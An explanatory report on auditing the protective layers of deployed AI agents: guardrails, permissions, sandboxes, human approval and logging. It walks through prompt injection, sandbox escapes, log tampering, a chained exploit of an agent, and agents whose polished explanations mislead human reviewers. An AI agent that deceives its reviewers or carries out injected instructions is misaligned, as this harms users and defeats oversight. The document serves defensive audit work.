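# Security audits of deployed AI agents: assessing protective layers that outsiders cannot see

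## What is a deployed AI agent made of, and what is a security audit of one?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools and take actions over several steps with limited supervision. Companies deploy agents to answer customers, fill in forms, update sales records and do other routine office work. A security audit is a planned examination of an agent against stated criteria, ending in a reasoned opinion backed by evidence.

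Much of what protects a deployed agent is out of public view. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. For 23 of the 30 agents, it found no information about testing by outsiders. The data stop at the end of 2025 and cover only what companies publish, so an agent with a blank entry may have a good safeguard or none.

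The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, who says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Tools make mistakes more serious, because an agent with a refund tool can make a bad payment where a chatbot would only produce bad text.

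### One refund request, step by step

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses a refund agent as one of its examples, and this section uses a simplified version. A customer writes to a shop that a parcel arrived broken and asks for the money back. The shop is the deploying company, and it rents its main model from a model developer and a guardrail from a specialist vendor, which is a common arrangement.

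**Preparation.** The message first reaches the harness, the program around the model that manages prompts, tools and the order of steps. The harness gathers the chat history, any stored facts about the customer and a description of each available tool. It adds these to the system prompt, the standing instructions the shop wrote for the model. The shop builds the harness or buys it from a platform, and the customer doesn't see the harness or the prompt it assembles.

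A guardrail is a component separate from the main model that checks inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. An **input guardrail** reads the request before the main model does. In OpenAI's example, one small model tests whether the message is on topic, another tests whether it is safe, a moderation service looks for harmful content, and simple rules limit length and block listed terms. If the message fails, the customer gets a stock reply and the refund agent never receives the request.

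Some companies buy this component as a service and see little beyond its verdict. Others download an open model and run it themselves, so they can examine every part of it. The second option is popular. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LlamaGuard3, one such guardrail, was downloaded 335,571 times in March 2025.

A guardrail can wrongly flag a harmless case, such as an angry but honest complaint (a false positive), or wrongly pass a harmful one (a false negative). The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) attributes false positives partly to inaccurate detectors but more to the unclear boundary between secure and insecure content. If that is right, better detectors will not eliminate all false positives.

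**Main model.** The model now reads the system prompt and the request. It may decline the request because its developer trained it to decline certain things. This is a model refusal, and it involves no guardrail. The model developer holds the weights (the numbers that training produced) and knows how the training went. The shop knows what it wrote in the system prompt, but it normally reaches the model over a network and cannot look inside it.

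The model uses the payment system only through a **tool call**, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, here an order number and a sum. The harness parses the request, runs the tool and appends the result to the list of messages. The model then reads the whole list again and produces the next step. A refund might take three or four turns of this loop to find the order, read the returns policy, check the photograph and pay. The shop may have written these tools itself or taken them from other suppliers, whose code it may never have read.

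Each turn brings in new text, some of it from strangers. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output, so that the model treats them as legitimate. Security writers call this indirect prompt injection, as opposed to direct prompt injection, in which the user types the malicious instructions into the conversation.

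**Permission check.** Before the payment goes out, ordinary code can check whether this agent is allowed to make it. OpenAI advises companies to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change data, whether the change is reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A shop might let refunds under $50 through and send larger ones to an employee. The shop sets these limits and can read them, but the customer learns at most that the refund is under review. The limits operate outside the model's reasoning, so if the shop has implemented them correctly, nothing written in the conversation can change them.

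An **output guardrail** checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It might remove another customer's address from the reply. In an agent, it may also check outgoing tool calls, including the one that makes the payment. The vendor that supplies the guardrail knows how it makes its decisions, but may know nothing about the shop's tools or refund policy.

**Log.** The harness can record the messages, tool calls, results and intermediate reasoning. Pirch and colleagues note that how much of this transcript reaches the user depends on the channel and how the operator has configured it. The shop keeps the full log and controls the software that writes it, so an outside auditor may ask for attestation, which is hardware-backed cryptographic proof of which code produced a record.

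In this report, a protective layer is any part of a deployed agent meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a content filter, permissions or human approval. Many writers call these layers "safeguards". To the customer they can look like one thing. Yang and colleagues model a system in which the input guardrail, the main model and the output guardrail all return the same bare refusal. An outsider who receives it faces three separate problems. Guardrail detection is finding out whether any guardrail is present, refusal attribution is finding out which layer produced a given refusal, and guardrail identification is finding out which particular guardrail the agent runs, whether in its original form or with further training.

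### What an audit concludes, and on what evidence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms describes a *security audit* as an independent review of a system's records and activities to test whether its controls are adequate and comply with policy, look for breaches and recommend changes. The glossary's *audit* entry adds that the auditor gathers evidence and judges it objectively against criteria. This addition matters most here because, without criteria, an examiner can report observations but cannot say whether the system passed.

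People often use "audit" loosely for other exercises, which answer different questions.

| Exercise | What it concludes | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How often a system gave the desired response on a fixed set of cases | Scored outputs |
| Red-team exercise | Whether testers playing the attacker managed to make the system misbehave | Transcripts of the attempts and their effects |
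| Penetration test | Which weaknesses let an authorised tester break in, within an agreed scope and time | Working intrusions that others can reproduce |
| Compliance certificate | Whether an organisation's controls met a named standard | Policies, records and samples of staff practice |
| Security audit | How far a particular system meets stated criteria | Whatever the criteria require, which may include results from all of the above |

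Suppose the shop's criterion is that an employee must approve every refund above $50. A guardrail's good benchmark score, such as stopping 98 of 100 hostile test messages, doesn't measure whether the shop meets this criterion. A red team that extracts a $400 refund has shown that the control fails, but a week of failed attempts is much weaker evidence that it works, because a better team might succeed. To conclude that the control works, an auditor would want to read the permission settings, confirm that every payment passes through them and run test transactions above and below the limit.

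HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, shows how much a buyer can learn from the substitutes. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot lists compliance with security and privacy regimes such as SOC 2 and HIPAA, and a firm called PacketLabs ran a penetration test, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. A buyer can conclude that a test took place and that HubSpot claims to meet general standards for handling data, but can't tell whether an agent built on Breeze would resist an instruction hidden in a customer's email. This pattern is common among developers of the business platforms in the index, who mostly define safety through compliance and data security and seldom test the agent itself.

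Auditors also differ in whether they work for the company they audit. *AgentLens* (2026) describes an in-house audit before release, in which a trusted engineer runs the agent in a controlled environment with its original defences in place and watches outputs, tool calls, logs and changes of state. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information, because they distrust companies' assessments of themselves. NIST's definition covers both. The in-house engineer can usually see more of the system but has less incentive to report bad news, so a reader of any audit needs to know who did it and what that person could see.

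An auditor of conventional software reconstructs events from logs and traces, and damage tends to appear as something concrete, such as an altered file or an abnormal process. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these records are incomplete when a model chose the action. A log may show an agent paying a $40 refund with valid credentials through the proper tool, with nothing out of order, even though a sentence planted in a document prompted the payment. The auditor also has to find out what the model had read before the payment and how that text led to it.

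### Why an audit of the model does not cover the agent

A company that deploys an agent might mistake the developer's safety report on the agent's main model for a report on the whole agent. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an "abstraction error", which means drawing a conclusion about a whole from an examination of one part.

The model in the shop's agent could be connected to a tool that only reads order histories or to one that pays out unlimited sums, and its weakness to prompt injection would be the same. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that an injection that does little damage in a tightly confined agent could leak data from one with broad access to files and stored passwords. Testing the model alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because they differ in the permissions that the deploying company set. *Agent Audit* (2026), which describes a tool for scanning agent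 software, likewise locates security risks in tool execution, how programs assemble prompts, and deployment settings.

Pirch and colleagues found direct evidence of a flaw outside the model in four widely used open-source agents, OpenClaw and three similar systems. All four enforce file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. Operating systems have long separated such functions so that an attacker who compromises one does not gain control of the other. Replacing the model would not fix this flaw. The study is a poor guide to how often hosted customer-service agents have it, because the four agents run on users' own machines with unusually broad powers. But it does show that an auditor has to look outside the model.

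*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, divides the agent into infrastructure, tools, behaviour and model, and argues that each needs its own kind of evidence. For example, an auditor generally cannot prove from source code that a server is open to the internet without a password, or use a fixed text pattern to determine whether someone has persuaded a model to act against its training. Yet documentation of whole agents is rare. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety reports for only four of the 30 products they studied, and they warn that regulators and buyers may be falsely reassured by documents that cover only the model.

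An audit of an agent can also depend on an audit of its underlying model. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company building on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined that model. Without that examination, an auditor can still establish some things, such as whether the shop's code stops every refund above $50. But whether the agent will give customers honest advice about their rights depends heavily on the model, so the audit is less credible on that question if no auditor has examined the model.

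### A black box for whom?

Black-box access means being able to send inputs and see outputs without seeing the components inside. White-box access means access to the internals, such as source code, configuration, prompts or model weights, and there are levels in between. Whether a component is a black box depends on who is examining it.

To the customer, the whole refund agent is a black box. The shop's engineers have white-box access to the system prompt, the permission rules and the log, but only black-box access to the rented model and the vendor's guardrail. The vendor has full knowledge of the guardrail but may know nothing about the payment tool behind it. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on business platforms as a joint product of the platform and its business customer, in which neither side fully controls or can see what the other contributed. HubSpot's Breeze has at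 least three layers from different parties, since it runs only on OpenAI's models, uses PurpleLlama, a set of protective tools from Meta, as a guardrail, and lets HubSpot's customers configure the agents.

So even an auditor whom the shop invites and gives all its passwords may be unable to inspect some parts of the system. Researchers have begun to treat this as normal. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tries to estimate whether a guardrail's decision was correct using only the input and the decision. Its experiments use three open-weight guardrails as stand-ins for products that buyers cannot inspect.

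The same observation can support different conclusions depending on how much of the system an examiner can inspect. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals guardrails actually account for, two text-only guardrails did not react to images. The researchers ran both guardrails themselves and knew that their own software dropped each image before it reached the guardrail, so they could conclude that the guardrails never received the images. They decline to draw that conclusion about a guardrail that a company rents and cannot inspect, because a lack of reaction there might mean either that the image never arrived or that the guardrail received it and let it pass.

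## Which protective layers should an audit examine, and what evidence settles each?

An auditor with inside access to the shop's refund agent should examine nine kinds of protective layer: the servers it runs on; its tool servers and skills; its credentials and permissions; the isolation of the environment where its code runs; checks on its tool calls; its input and output guardrails; the main model's refusals; human approval; and monitoring, logging and account enforcement across the system. No single method works for all nine. An auditor can find a known flaw in a minute by checking a server's version number, but needs many conversations to estimate how often a model refuses.

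### Four kinds of evidence

Yang and colleagues at Tencent built AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source security scanner for agents, around this difference. They distinguish four classes of evidence:

- **Signature evidence** is a known pattern that a tester observes directly, such as a version number with a published flaw or a configuration file that anyone can download.
- **Semantic evidence** comes from working out what code or text means. An example is an instruction hidden in the description of a tool.
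- **Behavioural evidence** appears only while the agent runs, for instance when it discloses its system prompt.
- **Statistical evidence** comes from many trials, because no single trial settles the matter.

They pair each layer with a kind of evidence: signatures for infrastructure, semantic reading for tool servers and skills, interaction for the agent's behaviour, and rates for the model. They argue that a test is valid only if it can produce the kind of evidence the property requires. For example, even a thousand scans of the shop's servers won't reveal whether the agent leaks its prompt. They also advise using the method that uses the fewest resources while still producing sufficient evidence. A language model could read server version numbers, but a fixed rule would be faster and more repeatable.

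The team makes this case mostly by example. The scanner's 1,443 vulnerability rules for 75 software components show its scope but, as the team acknowledges, not how well it works. The technical report gives error rates for only one module, skill scanning. The four layers also omit human approval and logging, and a test of refusals on a hosted model measures the model together with any guardrail in front of it.

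### Servers, tool servers and skills

Login requirements and regular updates should keep strangers out of the servers and software behind the agent. They tend to fail through ordinary mistakes, such as a model server left without a password or a web server that hands out a configuration file containing the shop's keys. A stranger who finds an open model server can use up expensive computing time or copy its models, and some exposed workflow platforms would let that person run code on the machine.

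The auditor checks what software is running at each address, which version it is and whether it requires a login. AI-Infra-Guard grades the results as verified, version-based or inferred. A verified finding means the scanner requested a sensitive file and received the actual file. A version-based finding means the version number falls in a range with a published flaw. An inferred finding means only that the scanner recognised the software. Of the 1,443 rules, 87 produce inferred findings by design, and others do so when the scanner can't read a version number. This is sensible for a first sweep, where a missed flaw does more harm than a false alarm, but an auditor should confirm an inferred result before reporting it as a finding.

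Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools on a separate server. Each tool comes with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The model reads the description as trusted text, so a hostile supplier can steer the agent without touching the shop's code. Some agents also accept skills, packages of instructions and scripts that users often install from marketplaces. Pirch and colleagues report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

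Vetting should keep out any tool whose behavior doesn't match its description. It fails when nobody reads the code, or when the supplier changes a tool after approval. The auditor compares each tool's stated purpose with what its code does. A keyword search can't settle this, because reading a password file may be legitimate for a settings manager but not for a weather tool. Without the source code, the auditor can still read the descriptions and call the tools. Yang and colleagues tell testers to judge a tool by its response, because sending a malicious input proves nothing unless the tool returns something it shouldn't, such as the contents of a database.

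Language models can do much of this reading, but their main fault is raising false alarms. The Tencent team tested its skill scanner on SkillTrustBench, its own benchmark of skills from public marketplaces. Running on Claude Opus 4.6, the scanner caught 99.7% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 6.6% of harmless ones. With GPT 5.5, it wrongly flagged 18.7% of harmless skills.

These results are better than ordinary use would produce, because the published rates imply that about 70% of the scored skills were harmful. If only 2% of the skills in a marketplace were harmful, the Claude version would raise about 20 correct alarms and 65 false ones per 1,000 skills. A flag is therefore a reason for someone to read the skill, and the finding is the passage of code or text that would do the damage.

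### Permissions, isolation and checks on tool calls

Permissions determine how much harm a hijacked agent can do. The refund agent needs to look up one customer's order and pay a limited sum, and its credentials (the keys and passwords it uses with other systems) should allow nothing more. The usual failure is a credential that allows more than the agent needs. Pirch and colleagues found that fine-grained permissions are uncommon. Even IronClaw, an agent whose developers put security first, has only four permissions for its sandboxed tools.

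The auditor lists every credential, works out what it allows and compares that with what the agent's job requires. The auditor then uses each credential directly, without the model, to attempt something forbidden on a test account. A key issued for refunds that can also read every customer's orders is a finding even if nobody has misused it.

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. The Frontier Model Forum warns about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, because an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent collect the data and send it out. The refund agent has all three, since it reads order records and strangers' messages and writes replies. An auditor can establish this from the settings alone. Whether the combination counts as a finding depends on the audit's criteria, because removing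 any of the three would make the agent less useful.

Permission failures are hard for outsiders to prove. Yang and colleagues call a leaked key objective evidence but apparent access to another customer's data subjective, because the tester needs context to judge it. A tester with two accounts can supply that context by placing an order in one and trying to read it from the other. Pirch and colleagues tried to take data from another user's session and succeeded on all four agents in their study.

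Isolation limits what running code can reach. A sandbox gives code access only to chosen files and network addresses, so a bad skill can't read the shop's passwords or rewrite the agent. Sandboxes often fail because they cover only part of the system. IronClaw confines the tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server. Nanobot, a deliberately small agent, comes with its sandbox switched off.

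Pirch and colleagues tested each agent against 16 attack scenarios, five of them aimed at sandboxing. They ran the agents in virtual machines, restored the same clean state before every test and monitored events such as file writes from within the operating system, which let them catch effects that a later step might have undone. OpenClaw, which uses no sandbox by default, failed all five sandboxing tests. Nanobot failed none once the researchers had switched its sandbox on, as its documentation recommends. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container, failed only by revealing its system prompt. But 11 of the 16 attacks succeeded against NemoClaw overall, so its good sandbox is weak evidence about its other layers.

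An auditor can run similar tests on the shop's actual settings, and any forbidden read, write or connection is a finding. The auditor should also test stored memory. In three of the four agents, a skill could write directly into the agent's memory, where a planted instruction might affect later conversations. The test did not apply to IronClaw.

In the shop, the check on tool calls is code that compares each refund with the $50 limit. Other companies may use a second model to judge whether a call looks safe. The check fails if a call can reach the payment system without passing through it, or if someone swaps the program behind an approved tool name. NemoClaw restricts file paths and keeps credentials away from the agent, but it still allows such a swap. The auditor therefore tests the limit and the routes around it, and confirms that the program that runs is the one the shop approved. A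 single refund over the limit without approval is a finding, even if it would rarely happen.

CaMeL, a design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, builds the check into the agent. It turns the user's request into a small program in a restricted language and tracks where each piece of data came from. A rule can then prevent text in a stranger's email from determining who receives a payment. An auditor can read and test such a rule like any other code.

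### Guardrails and model refusals

Guardrails should block hostile text and prevent leaks of private data, and the auditor needs to know their false positive and false negative rates. An auditor with access to the guardrail can measure both by sending it labelled examples in the languages and formats that customers use and counting the errors at the shop's own settings. A false negative rate of 5% is a finding only if the audit criteria set a maximum below 5%.

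The auditor also confirms that every channel passes through the guardrail, including tool results, files and images. A channel that bypasses it is a finding, regardless of the guardrail's error rates. An outsider sees only the combined effect of the guardrail and the model.

The main model's refusals should cover harmful requests that nobody wrote a rule for. Training makes a refusal likely, but the model may still comply if the request is reworded or comes after a long conversation, so the auditor measures how often it refuses. AI-Infra-Guard combines about 7,250 harmful prompts from 16 collections with a library of ways to vary them, and a second model judges each response. The measured rate depends on the prompts, the variations and the judge, so it means little unless the auditor reports all three.

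Whether a model refuses an attack also depends on the agent around it. Pirch and colleagues repeated their tests of IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, and both models carried out most of the attacks without objection, though some prompts needed adapting. The researchers attribute this to the agent's prompt, which gave the model a helpful identity and led it to treat its surroundings as safe. If they are right, the agent may refuse less often than the bare model did in the developer's tests. The auditor should measure the refusal rate again with the shop's prompt and tools in place.

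To test resistance to prompt injection, AI-Infra-Guard plants a harmless marker in a document and checks whether the marker appears in the agent's reply, which makes the result easy to judge. But the tester pastes the document into an ordinary chat message. Real emails and web pages reach the agent by another route, which the shop may handle differently. An auditor working with the shop can test the email route by sending a real email to a test inbox.

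### Human approval, monitoring and account enforcement

Human approval should let a person stop a costly or irreversible action before it happens. The code has to hold the action until someone approves it, which the auditor can test by attempting a refund above the limit. The reviewer also has to notice when something is wrong, which is harder to ensure. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some users ignore approval requests or click through them, creating "the illusion of oversight". The agent can also mislead the reviewer. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, counts this among the ten main risks of agents. Its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes confident, polished explanations that led people to approve harmful actions.

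An auditor can test the reviewers by checking how long they take and how often they decline requests and, with the shop's consent, by putting some bad requests in the queue. If staff approve nine bad refunds out of ten, the approval step is failing even though its code works. There is no accepted pass mark. The Forum lists the effect of fatigue among the questions that need study.

Monitoring and logging can help someone notice a harmful action, stop the next one and reconstruct what happened, but they can't prevent the first. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber security and intelligence agency, suggests live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to halt the agent. The auditor can test these together in a drill by triggering a harmless but forbidden action, checking whether an alert reaches a person, timing the response and asking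 that person to stop the agent. Afterwards, the auditor compares the log with what happened.

A missing log entry, an alert that nobody opened, and a log that an attacker can alter through the agent are all findings. Pirch and colleagues altered logs this way in three of their four agents.

Account-level enforcement means restricting or closing a user's account after a pattern of misuse. It can catch someone who makes hundreds of slightly different attempts that each look minor, but it is weak if that person can open another account. An outside tester learns little about this layer, because a lack of reaction might mean nobody noticed or someone is quietly watching. To test it properly, the auditor needs the company's enforcement records and a test account whose misuse should trigger a response.

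| Layer | Question | Evidence that settles it | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed infrastructure | Can strangers get in? | Confirmed access; a version match is weaker | Yes, with permission |
| Tool servers and skills | Does each tool do only what it claims? | Code, descriptions and tool responses | Partly, if these are public |
| Credentials and permissions | What could a hijacked agent do? | Settings and attempts at forbidden actions | Partly, with two accounts |
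| Isolation | Can code reach outside its sandbox? | Records from the operating system | Rarely |
| Checks on tool calls | Does every route pass through the check? | Code and test calls around the limit | Can show a gap, but not its absence |
| Guardrails | How often do they err, and what do they cover? | Error rates and a map of channels | Only together with the model |
| Model refusals | How often do harmful requests succeed? | A rate over many trials in the real agent | Only together with the guardrails |
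| Human approval | Does the action wait, and do reviewers notice problems? | Test transactions and planted bad requests | Very little |
| Monitoring, logs and accounts | Does someone notice and respond? | A drill, compared with the records | Very little |

### Two findings that test the argument

The Tencent team's pairing of evidence with layers is a good default, but the evidence an auditor needs also depends on the exact claim, as two hypothetical findings for the refund agent show.

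Suppose a scanner reports that the shop's model server runs version 0.7.9 and that a published flaw affects every version below 0.8.0. This is deterministic evidence, because the same input always gives the same result. It shows that the server reports an affected version, but not that an attacker could use the flaw, since the shop may have disabled the affected feature.

A deterministic result can also be wrong. AI-Infra-Guard ranks the version label "latest" above any number, so a rule for versions "below 0.8.0" won't flag a year-old installation that reports that label. The scanner also removes the suffix from trial releases, so it treats 1.0.0rc1 as 1.0.0 even if the developers fixed a flaw between the two. Confirming the exposure directly, when the auditor can do so safely, provides better evidence than the version number.

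For the statistical finding, suppose the auditor sends the agent 100 hostile requests and it refuses them all. If the requests were independent trials and typical of what attackers send, the attackers' true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a shop that received 1,000 such requests a month, about 30 could succeed. The Tencent argument holds here, since a single refusal would have shown almost nothing.

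If the agent reveals another customer's address even once, the claim that it never does so is false, and the auditor can report that without estimating a rate. Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three trials. That rule is sensible for testing whether an attack is possible, but it doesn't measure how often the attack works.

One of their results shows why auditors can't choose a method based on the layer alone. The attack that steals data from another user's session worked on IronClaw with their main model, but did not succeed with GPT-5.5 within the test's budget. IronClaw's design was the same both times and lacked a proper barrier between users. An auditor who watched only the agent's behaviour with GPT-5.5 might have recorded a pass, missing a flaw that reading the design would have revealed.

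### Limits that hold and measures that lower the odds

The Frontier Model Forum separates deterministic controls from probabilistic ones. Permissions, sandboxes and coded checks on tool calls are deterministic because they enforce a limit whatever the model does, provided they work and cover every route. Classifiers and model refusals are probabilistic because they only make harm less likely. Human approval combines both, since code can hold a payment for review but can't make the reviewer pay attention.

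An auditor can sort the layers by assuming, as Pirch and colleagues do, that the model is completely untrusted and that security must hold even if an attacker controls its output. Written instructions fail this test because later text can override them. The agents in their study usually keep security guidance in text files that the model reads, which leaves it open to this problem. If the shop's only protection is a system prompt that forbids refunds above $50, even a firmly worded prompt is only a probabilistic control.

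The difference matters because attackers can try again. If a classifier misses 2% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better, and one who sends near-copies of the same message may do worse. A coded $50 limit that works on the first attempt will keep working on later ones.

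An audit should therefore judge hard limits by a different standard from classifiers and refusals. For a hard limit, the auditor checks that the rule is right and covers every route, and a single bypass is a failure. For a classifier or a refusal, the auditor reports how often it stops a described set of attacks. That rate may go out of date when the company changes the model or attackers change their methods, and even a very good rate can't show that a serious harm is impossible.

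An auditor can assume that every classifier and refusal has failed, then work out the worst outcome that the hard limits still allow. In the shop, that might be a long series of $40 refunds, each within the rules. A cap on the daily total would reduce that loss more reliably than a better classifier.

Hard limits can block legitimate work, and the Forum accepts that on their own they may not give the right balance of security and usefulness. They also do little to prevent harm done only through words. No permission setting stops the agent from giving a customer false advice about a refund, so an error rate may be the best evidence the auditor can get for that risk.

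### What the published guidance covers and omits

OWASP published its list in December 2025 and credits more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). The ten risks are hijacked goals, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain flaws, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present all ten as lessons from experience, but they name an incident for only six in their launch article.

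The OWASP list is useful for scope because it has separate headings for memory and for communication between agents, which AI-Infra-Guard's four layers do not. The scanner labels its agent test findings with the OWASP categories. But because the list is organised by what goes wrong, it has no heading for poor logging or guardrail error rates. "Tool misuse" is also too broad to be a test, since two auditors could report on it after checking different things. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a guide from a security vendor, describes another OWASP idea, "least agency", under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as its task needs. This is closer to a criterion, and an auditor could apply it by asking the shop to justify each action the agent takes without approval.

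The Frontier Model Forum organises its brief by control, which makes it more useful for an inventory. The brief covers the model, system controls, the harness, tools and human oversight, and explains that developers, deploying companies, tool suppliers and users control different layers. It doesn't say what evidence would show that a control works, and it notes that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks or testing methods. It also sets no minimum for what developers must disclose, which matters to an auditor because the Forum represents large AI developers. It gives little attention to account enforcement because it is about harm to agents and their users, not criminals who use agents for cyberattacks.

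In May 2026, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published broader joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability, then gives practices for designing, developing and deploying agents. Accountability is a useful addition because the OWASP list has no such heading. In its summary of the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. An auditor can use this advice to question whether the shop should have given its agent the power to pay at all, but needs more specific criteria to judge the payment controls themselves.

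NIST may eventually supply these criteria through overlays, each of which adapts SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project that had "AI Systems" in its name until October 2026, proposes separate overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems. So far, the project page has an annotated outline only for predictive AI. For now, auditors can take criteria for servers and access rights from existing standards, which the Forum also considers relevant to infrastructure. For the guardrail and the model's refusals, someone still has to decide what error rate is acceptable, and the audit should record who decided.

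## How does an audit run from scope to report, and what have audits found?

An audit of an agent follows roughly the same order as an ordinary penetration test: permission, scope, inventory, threat model, tests, severity rating, report, repair and retest. It adds two steps. The auditor measures how the agent handles harmless requests before attacking it, and tests the layers together in realistic scenarios after examining them separately. The example below takes the shop's refund agent through the whole sequence, and its flaw and figures are invented. The criterion is still that an employee must approve every refund above $50.

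### Before the first test

The shop starts by signing a letter that authorises named testers to attack its agent between two dates, and rules of engagement go with it. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists what security teams normally settle before a penetration test: the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials, the conditions for stopping, a duty to notify the client if testers come across production data, and how testers keep and destroy evidence. The test will also touch things owned by the model developer, the guardrail vendor and the payment company. The shop can't give permission for them, so the auditor reads their terms and asks for written consent where the terms require it.

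The scope specifies the agent's version, the channels to test and the criteria. The shop's scope includes web chat, email and every tool that moves money, but excludes the payment company's servers. The final report also lists these exclusions so that readers don't assume the auditor tested everything and found nothing else wrong.

For the inventory, the auditor compares the shop's list of components with what the harness loads. The list has five tools, but the harness loads six. The sixth pays "goodwill credits" to a customer's card. Staff added it one December to compensate people for late parcels and then forgot about it.

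The threat model sets out who might attack, what access they start with and what they would want. For the shop, the auditor picks a customer with an account and a stranger who can only place text where the agent will read it, such as a courier's tracking page. Starting access can greatly change the outcome. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two audits they carried out at IBM Research in 2025, one of them on an assistant that fixes software bugs. They distinguished people who could only report bugs, and had to wait for an owner of the code to start the assistant, from people who could also change the code, and so could start the assistant themselves and supply the files it worked on.

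### From harmless requests to full scenarios

The auditor begins testing with 200 real requests from the previous year, after replacing the customers' details. The agent settles 191 correctly, refuses six honest claims and misreads three. All 38 refunds above $50 wait for an employee's approval, so on this evidence the approval rule looks sound. The auditor will later use these results as a baseline to check whether a repair has made the agent less useful. They also help the auditor interpret the attack tests, because an agent that refused every request would resist every attack.

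The auditor then examines each protective layer, using the kind of evidence that layer needs. The code for the approval rule shows that the refund tool itself compares the amount with $50. The goodwill tool has its own key to the payment system and never makes that comparison. The auditor calls the goodwill tool without going through the model and requests $400 for a test account. The payment goes through, and no employee receives a request to approve it.

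This proves that the gap exists, but not that a customer could reach it through the agent. A tester therefore plays a customer with a $180 order and complains about it in the web chat. In three of 20 conversations, the agent pays more than $50 through the goodwill tool. One such payment is enough to fail the criterion. This rate is only a rough guide to how often such payments would happen, since one tester conducted all the conversations.

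Testing full scenarios can also reveal harm that tests of single layers would miss. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a NIST centre since renamed, worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two traditional software flaws and at first judged them useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through the content it reads, and this worked about half the time. The combined attack could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

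OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. These details come from OpenAI itself. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies' posts for the improvements that followed. Even so, the case is a good reason to report a flaw even when the next layer seems to cover it.

VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities. FAR.AI was more worried about a design weakness that a count of successful attacks would not have revealed. The product relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which made the monitor a potential single point of failure.

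### Severity, report and retest

The auditor rates the goodwill flaw by weighing the possible harm against the effort an attacker would need. Any customer could exploit it without technical skill, and the tool has no upper limit. But the flaw exposes no personal data, and the payment company caps the shop's payouts at $5,000 a day. The auditor rates it high, one step below critical.

Another auditor might choose differently, so it helps to agree on the severity scale in advance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organisations that train or test very capable agents to set severity criteria for incidents. It also lists incident severity scores as an area for future work. The advice applies to audits too, because a company that chooses the scale after seeing the findings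 has an incentive to pick one that gives low ratings.

The report entry for the flaw lists the criterion, the dates of the tests, and the versions of the model, harness and system prompt. It shows where in the code the check is missing and includes the record of the $400 payment and all 20 conversations, including the 17 that failed. The auditor notes that the guardrail vendor allowed no inspection of its product. Only the shop receives the exact wording that worked, and any public summary describes the flaw by its class.

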